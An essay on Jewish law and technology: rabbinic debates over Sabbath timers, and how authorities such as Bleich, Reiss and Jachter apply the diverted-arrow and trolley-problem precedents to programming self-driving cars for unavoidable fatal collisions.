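Bleich discusses timers briefly and permits them in principle. The subject comes up because some people set fax machines on Friday to send messages that evening, when rates were lower. R. Meir Brandsdorfer compared this to having a non-Jew work in a Jew's house on the Sabbath, which the Sages forbade because onlookers might think the Jew had ordered the work. R. Shimon Diskin answered that the Sages had banned labour by a non-Jew but not labour by "an inanimate object". His answer relies on the principle that whatever a rabbinic ban does not cover remains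 permitted, which Bleich calls "beyond dispute".

R. Isaac Liebes objected to automatic devices by analogy with marriage, which a couple may not arrange on a weekday to take effect on the Sabbath. Bleich calls the analogy "simply incorrect", because the rabbis forbade the change in legal status on the Sabbath, whenever the couple arranged it, whereas the prohibition of labour applies to the act. A candle lit on Friday may therefore go on burning, and "automatic timers are similarly permitted".

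Feinstein disagreed in a 1976 responsum, which Kurtz analyses in *Unpacking the Iggerot* (2025). Feinstein considered the old question of why someone who lights a candle on Friday isn't kindling throughout the Sabbath, given that the Talmud compares a fire to an arrow shot by the person who lit it. The medieval commentary *Nimukei Yosef* answers that the law treats an arrow as having hit its target when it leaves the bow. The person's part is therefore over on Friday, and the same should be true of someone who sets a timer.

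Feinstein was not satisfied with that, because a candle is already burning when the Sabbath begins, whereas a timer starts the labour on the Sabbath itself. He also argued that the Sages forbade even asking a non-Jew to do labour, and setting a machine to do it involves more than speech. He concluded that they would have banned timers if they had known of them. Baruch Gigi's Hebrew lesson on the Sabbath clock quotes Feinstein's warning that people could use timers to perform every labour and run every factory on the Sabbath.

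He made an exception for lights, because halakhah already let people ask a non-Jew to light lamps for communal prayer and certain festive meals. He also reportedly accepted thermostats, since they respond to their surroundings rather than starting at a set time. Kurtz wonders whether that exception would apply to modern thermostats, which can run on a schedule.

Bleich says that Feinstein's view "has not been widely accepted", and Kurtz's account supports this. A standard guide to the Sabbath permits timers without mentioning Feinstein's objection, and Yosef wrote that rabbis today have no power to create new prohibitions. Kurtz replies that Feinstein did not claim that power and wrote only that timers were worthy of being forbidden.

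Feinstein's argument is weak as law because it rests on what the Sages would have decided. His worry about factories is harder to dismiss, since Bleich's test is whether there is a human act on the Sabbath, and a fully automatic factory started by a timer need not involve one. Older law partly addresses this worry. Isserles forbade loading a water mill before the Sabbath because passers-by would hear it grinding and suspect its owner of working. Auerbach applied that rule to radios and microphones, even automatic ones, but it does not cover machinery too quiet to be heard outside.

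## How a self-driving car may be programmed for a fatal collision

A self-driving car can kill someone, whereas a timer set on Friday does at worst something that halakhah forbids on the Sabbath. In some emergencies, the car will kill someone whichever way it turns. In *Autonomous Automobiles and the Trolley Problem*, Bleich argues that such emergencies are inevitable because cars are heavy and fast, and even with perfect sensors and algorithms they cannot always avoid something that suddenly changes direction.

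Sefaria's class sheet *Rabbi Reiss on Self-Driving Cars* reproduces the opening of Bleich's essay, including his example of a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The crash will kill all five unless the car swerves right and kills an elderly pedestrian crossing the road. In the version Rabbi Chaim Jachter discusses, the five are pedestrians in the car's path and the other person is a bystander on the sidewalk.

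Bleich thinks that a driver may not swerve and kill one person to save five, but that a programmer may write code that makes the car do so.

### The diverted arrow

Both conclusions start from the Hazon Ish's case of a diverted arrow, which spares a crowd but kills one person who had been in no danger. Jachter relays a report, from a book by one of the Hazon Ish's students, that a taxi driver in Haifa had asked the question. His brakes had failed on a hill, and he had steered away from a group of people and killed one person instead. The Hazon Ish's case predates Philippa Foot's 1967 example of a runaway tram, from which philosophers developed the trolley problem.

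The nearest precedent seemed to forbid deflecting the arrow. It comes from the Palestinian Talmud, which has less authority than the Babylonian Talmud. Armed men tell a group of travellers to hand over one person or die together, and by law they must all die rather than hand anyone over. The Bible appears to contain a counterexample, since the people of Abel saved their town by giving up Sheba son of Bichri, a rebel against King David. R. Yohanan explained that the besiegers had named Sheba, so the townspeople did not choose the victim. Resh Lakish also required that the named person deserve death, as Sheba did, and Maimonides followed him.

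The Hazon Ish thought the arrow might be different. Handing someone over to killers is a cruel act in itself, and it saves the others only because of the circumstances. Deflecting an arrow is by its nature a rescue, and the one victim dies because he happens to be where it lands. But deflecting the arrow is worse in another respect, because the person who does it kills with his own hands, while the travellers would only deliver a man to his killers. The Hazon Ish left the question open.

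R. Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem authority best known for his medical responsa, ruled firmly in favour of doing nothing, and gave the same ruling for a driver heading towards a crowd. R. Asher Weiss could make sense of the lenient view only if the rescuer held a shield over the crowd and the arrow bounced off it, because then the rescuer's own force would not kill the victim. He too left the matter unresolved.

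R. Shaul Yisraeli ruled on a real case of this kind in the early 1980s, when a building full of Israeli soldiers collapsed in Tyre, Lebanon. To reach a larger group trapped on the lower floors in time, rescuers would have had to destroy the upper floors, where a smaller group was still alive. Yisraeli forbade it, saying that even indirect killing was forbidden if the victim would otherwise live. The rescuers saved the smaller group but could not reach the others in time.

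Bleich also favours inaction. He explains the line between rescue and killing with two decisions from the Holocaust. In Vilna the Nazis ordered the Jewish council to list people for deportation to the death camps, and the rabbis forbade the council to do so. In Kovna the Nazis gave the council several thousand white cards for able-bodied workers and said that everyone else would be deported. The rabbis there advised the council to hand out the cards. Bleich thinks the two groups of rabbis applied the same law to different acts, though at least one historian thought they disagreed about the law. In his view, putting someone on the list condemned that person, whereas giving someone a card saved a person already condemned. He acknowledges that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would object that the outcome was the same.

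By the same reasoning, a doctor in an emergency room may treat several patients quickly before spending a long time on one, because the doctor does nothing to cause the death of the patient who has to wait. Bleich does not think this reasoning applies to the arrow, because the bystander's act directly kills someone who had been safe, however good his motive.

### Passengers who will soon die anyway

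In *Sacrificing the Few to Save the Many* (2010), Bleich had already applied this view to United Airlines Flight 93, the hijacked plane that crashed on September 11, 2001, before reaching its target in Washington. Jachter says the essay is about the plane that hit the Pentagon, but Bleich says that fighter jets could not have intercepted that plane. They could probably have reached Flight 93.

The passengers on Flight 93 would soon have died if the hijackers had succeeded, so shooting the plane down seems easier to defend than deflecting the arrow. Bleich therefore has to show that even a short remainder of life counts. He uses a Talmudic case in which two people are in a desert with enough water to get only one of them to safety. Ben Petura says they should share it, although both will die. R. Akiva says the owner should drink it, because "your life takes precedence". According to the Hazon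 Ish, R. Akiva excuses the owner only because he is saving himself, and a third person who owned the water and was in no danger would have to divide it equally.

Taken literally, this means that the third person should let two people die slightly later rather than save one of them. Bleich accepts the principle and reasons that if a person may not ignore someone's last hours even to save many others, he certainly may not shorten those hours by his own act.

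The hijackers had no such protection, because halakhah permits killing a pursuer, a person who is trying to kill someone else, when that is necessary to save the victim. The passengers were not pursuing anyone. R. Saul Mordecai Arieli argued for shooting down a hijacked plane by comparing it to a childbirth in which mother and baby will both die unless someone kills the baby, which some authorities allow. Bleich replies that those authorities allow it because the mother and the baby are each a danger to the other, whereas the passengers were not a danger to anyone.

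The class sheet on Sefaria quotes R. Aryeh Lawrence, who asked R. Chaim Kanievsky of Bnei Brak about a hijacked plane. Kanievsky said he was in doubt. Jachter accepts Bleich's general rule but thinks it does not apply to this case. He argues that an attack on a country is an act of war, and that in war a government may risk some citizens' lives to defend the rest. Because his objection is limited to war, it does not affect ordinary traffic.

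In the 2019 essay, Bleich requires inaction even when acting would put nobody new in danger. If a car is about to hit several people, he forbids the driver to swerve so that it hits only one of them. Weiss disagrees with him on this point. Bleich also says that the archer who shot the arrow may not deflect it towards a bystander.

Bleich's evidence about the archer comes from Tosafot, a medieval commentary, on Shabbat 4a. A man who sticks dough to an oven wall on the Sabbath breaks the biblical ban on baking only when a crust forms, but taking the dough out sooner breaks a rabbinic rule. Tosafot offer one possible explanation, that a man who leaves the dough in because of the rabbinic rule is not guilty of baking. Bleich infers that an archer who refrains from a second wrongful act is not guilty of murder.

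Jachter finds this startling, and his objections are strong. The Talmud concludes that the man should remove the dough, so Tosafot were explaining a possibility that it rejects. Also, a rule that exempts someone from liability for baking may not exempt him from liability for murder. Rabbi Yona Reiss thinks that an archer, or a driver who created the danger, may be obliged to reduce the number of people he kills.

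### Why the programmer is different

This account of Bleich's argument about the programmer follows Jachter's summary. Jachter credits the argument to an "aforementioned" article in *Tradition*. He cites two of Bleich's *Tradition* essays in the series, but he must mean the 2019 one, because the 2010 essay does not discuss self-driving cars.

Bleich begins with Isserles's ruling that people may protect themselves from damage even if it then falls on someone else. For example, the owner of a field may build a barrier to keep out floodwater before it arrives, although it will flow into his neighbour's field instead. Once the water has flooded his field, he may not divert it onto the neighbour's land.

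The Shach (R. Shabbetai ha-Kohen), a seventeenth-century commentator, gave a similar rule for government decrees. Before a decree names its victims, a person may act to avoid being one of them, even though others will suffer in his place. The code *Shulchan Aruch HaRav* lets residents try to keep soldiers from being quartered in their city if they act before the soldiers enter.

In all these cases people are protecting themselves, but a programmer is usually protecting strangers. Bleich therefore relies on R. Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague, who held in his responsa, the *Noda BeYehudah*, that a bystander may take such preventive steps too. Bleich concludes that a programmer may instruct cars in advance to preserve as many lives as possible, and that writing the instruction is an act of rescue.

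The flood case alone does not distinguish the programmer from the person who deflects the arrow. An arrow in flight has not yet hit anyone, just as approaching water has not yet entered the field, and Weiss's shield looks much like Isserles's barrier. The Shach's case helps Bleich more because a decree that names nobody has no particular victims, whereas an arrow in flight already threatens a particular crowd. Similarly, when the programmer writes the code, the truck has not left its lane, and nobody knows who will be in the car or crossing the road.

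Rabbi Yehoshua Flug of Yeshiva University had made a similar point in 2017. He argued that programming the car is not "killing with one's own hands", the problem that troubled the Hazon Ish, because the programmers do not act at the time of the dilemma and aim only to save the many.

Rabbi Yosef Sprung and colleagues, at an institute on technology and halakhah that Weiss leads, reach the same result by reasoning from probabilities. In their view the programmer considers only "statistical man" and never compares actual people. He tries to improve everyone's chance of survival. They say this meets two conditions they find in the Hazon Ish: the individual's death is incidental, not a means of saving the others, and nobody kills him by hand.

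This argument is most persuasive when people are equally likely to be in the larger or the smaller group. Someone who drives on some days and walks on others might well accept a rule that saves the greater number. Bleich's example is harder, because a person who never rides in self-driving cars may be the pedestrian hit when one swerves away from a truck, but will never be one of the passengers it saves.

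Bleich says programmers are not always allowed to minimise deaths. For example, they may not program a car to drive off a cliff, killing its occupant, to avoid a head-on collision with a full bus. This is partly because of R. Akiva's principle that a person's own life comes first, and partly because people may not kill themselves to save others. Jachter adds that a number of authorities would permit the sacrifice if the occupant would die in any case.

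This limit is hard to reconcile with the argument from programming in advance. When the programmer writes the code, he knows neither the future occupant nor the future pedestrian, and sparing the bus would save more lives. Another difficulty is that R. Akiva's principle applies to someone saving himself. On the Hazon Ish's reading, which Bleich adopted in 2010, a third person with water to give may not favour either traveller, and the programmer is also a third person. The limit would make more sense if the programmer were acting on the occupant's behalf, but then it would be less clear why he may also count the lives of strangers.

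### Reiss's objections

Hebert's *The Talmud and Self-Driving Cars* describes a talk on autonomous vehicles that Reiss, then head of the Chicago Rabbinical Court, gave to a Stanford class on Jewish law. Reiss does not accept Bleich's argument. According to Jachter, he first invokes Waldenberg's caution that rules about avoiding damage may not apply to decisions about who lives and who dies. Bleich's examples of floods and soldiers do involve property, and a neighbour can be compensated for a ruined crop. The Shach's decree might be a closer precedent, depending on what the decree threatens, but Jachter reports it among laws about money and does not say that lives were at stake.

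Reiss's second objection concerns how the car works. He imagines a farmer who, before any flood, builds a system to detect water entering his field and divert it into his neighbour's. The farmer may not divert the water himself once it has come in, so Reiss thinks he may not build a system to do it for him. By the same reasoning, a programmer may not program a car to make a swerve that he would not be allowed to make himself.

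Reiss's diverter is much closer to a self-driving car than the barrier is, because the car's software responds to an emergency by steering towards a person, whereas a barrier only keeps the water out.

Sabbath law would not help Bleich much here, although it lets people set up on Friday what they may not do on Saturday, and Jachter does not report him using it as a reply. The Sabbath ban applies to acts on a particular day, but murder is forbidden every day, so acting early does not put a killing outside the ban on murder. Bleich would still have to show that programming the car is not killing at all. Calling it indirect would not satisfy Yisraeli, who forbade indirect killing in the case of the collapsed building.

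Reiss also gives the example of an airliner programmed to hit a smaller building if hijackers fly it towards a large one. The people in the smaller building did not create the danger, and he asks who says that they must die to save others. He cites the *Kesef Mishneh*, R. Joseph Karo's commentary on Maimonides. The Talmud explains that a man may not kill to save himself because he cannot know that his blood is redder than the other person's. Karo writes that this ban comes from tradition and that the Talmud's reason only explains it, so the ban applies even where the reason might not, such as when killing one person would save five.

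Rabbi Yaakov Medan, by contrast, defends killing one to save five as common sense and says the Palestinian Talmud's case applies only in wartime. Jachter thinks Karo's answer rules out Medan's argument as well.

Jachter also thinks it would be wrong to kill a bystander because other people were reckless enough to be in the road illegally. Sprung and colleagues likewise say that someone who has no right to be in the road cannot require anyone else to die for him. If cars are to follow that principle, their programmers must consider whether each person is where the law allows him to be, as well as how many lives are at stake. Jachter concludes that there are formidable opinions in favour of programming a car to kill one person instead of many, but that the question is still open.

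Reiss still thinks that self-driving cars are worth a small risk if they greatly reduce road deaths. He compares them to the smallpox inoculation that R. Israel Lipschutz permitted in the nineteenth century, even though Lipschutz estimated that it gave the disease to one person in a thousand. Reiss therefore accepts an argument from overall chances of survival for using the cars, but not for letting them swerve into someone. His position is consistent if it matters that an inoculation is not aimed at anyone, whereas an instruction to swerve directs the car at whoever is in its new path.

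### Keeping a human responsible

In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a responsum that the Conservative law committee approved without dissent, Daniel Nevins asks whether engineers should build halakhic ethics into autonomous systems and let these systems make life-or-death decisions. He takes the case for automation seriously, noting that driver error causes about 90 per cent of the more than 30,000 road deaths in the United States each year. But he wants a human to remain responsible for such decisions.

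Bleich's programmer may satisfy that requirement. When a crash takes a fraction of a second, nobody has time to approve the swerve, so a human can make the decision only beforehand. Nevins describes a level of machine ethics called "operational morality", in which a machine stays within limits that reflect its designers' moral principles. He considers such a machine entirely passive in moral reasoning. That description fits Bleich's car, whose computer carries out its programmer's instructions.

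The two differ more over systems whose behaviour nobody has specified. Nevins points out that deep neural networks, which learn from data, can have as many as 150 layers between input and output, and that people cannot follow what happens inside them. Bleich's argument depends on a programmer having chosen a response in advance in order to save lives. If a car has learned from examples how to react to an oncoming truck, there may be no such choice to justify. Its engineers could still train it to save as many people as possible, and Sprung's reasoning would support that. They would then be responsible for the aim, but might not know in advance whom the car would hit.
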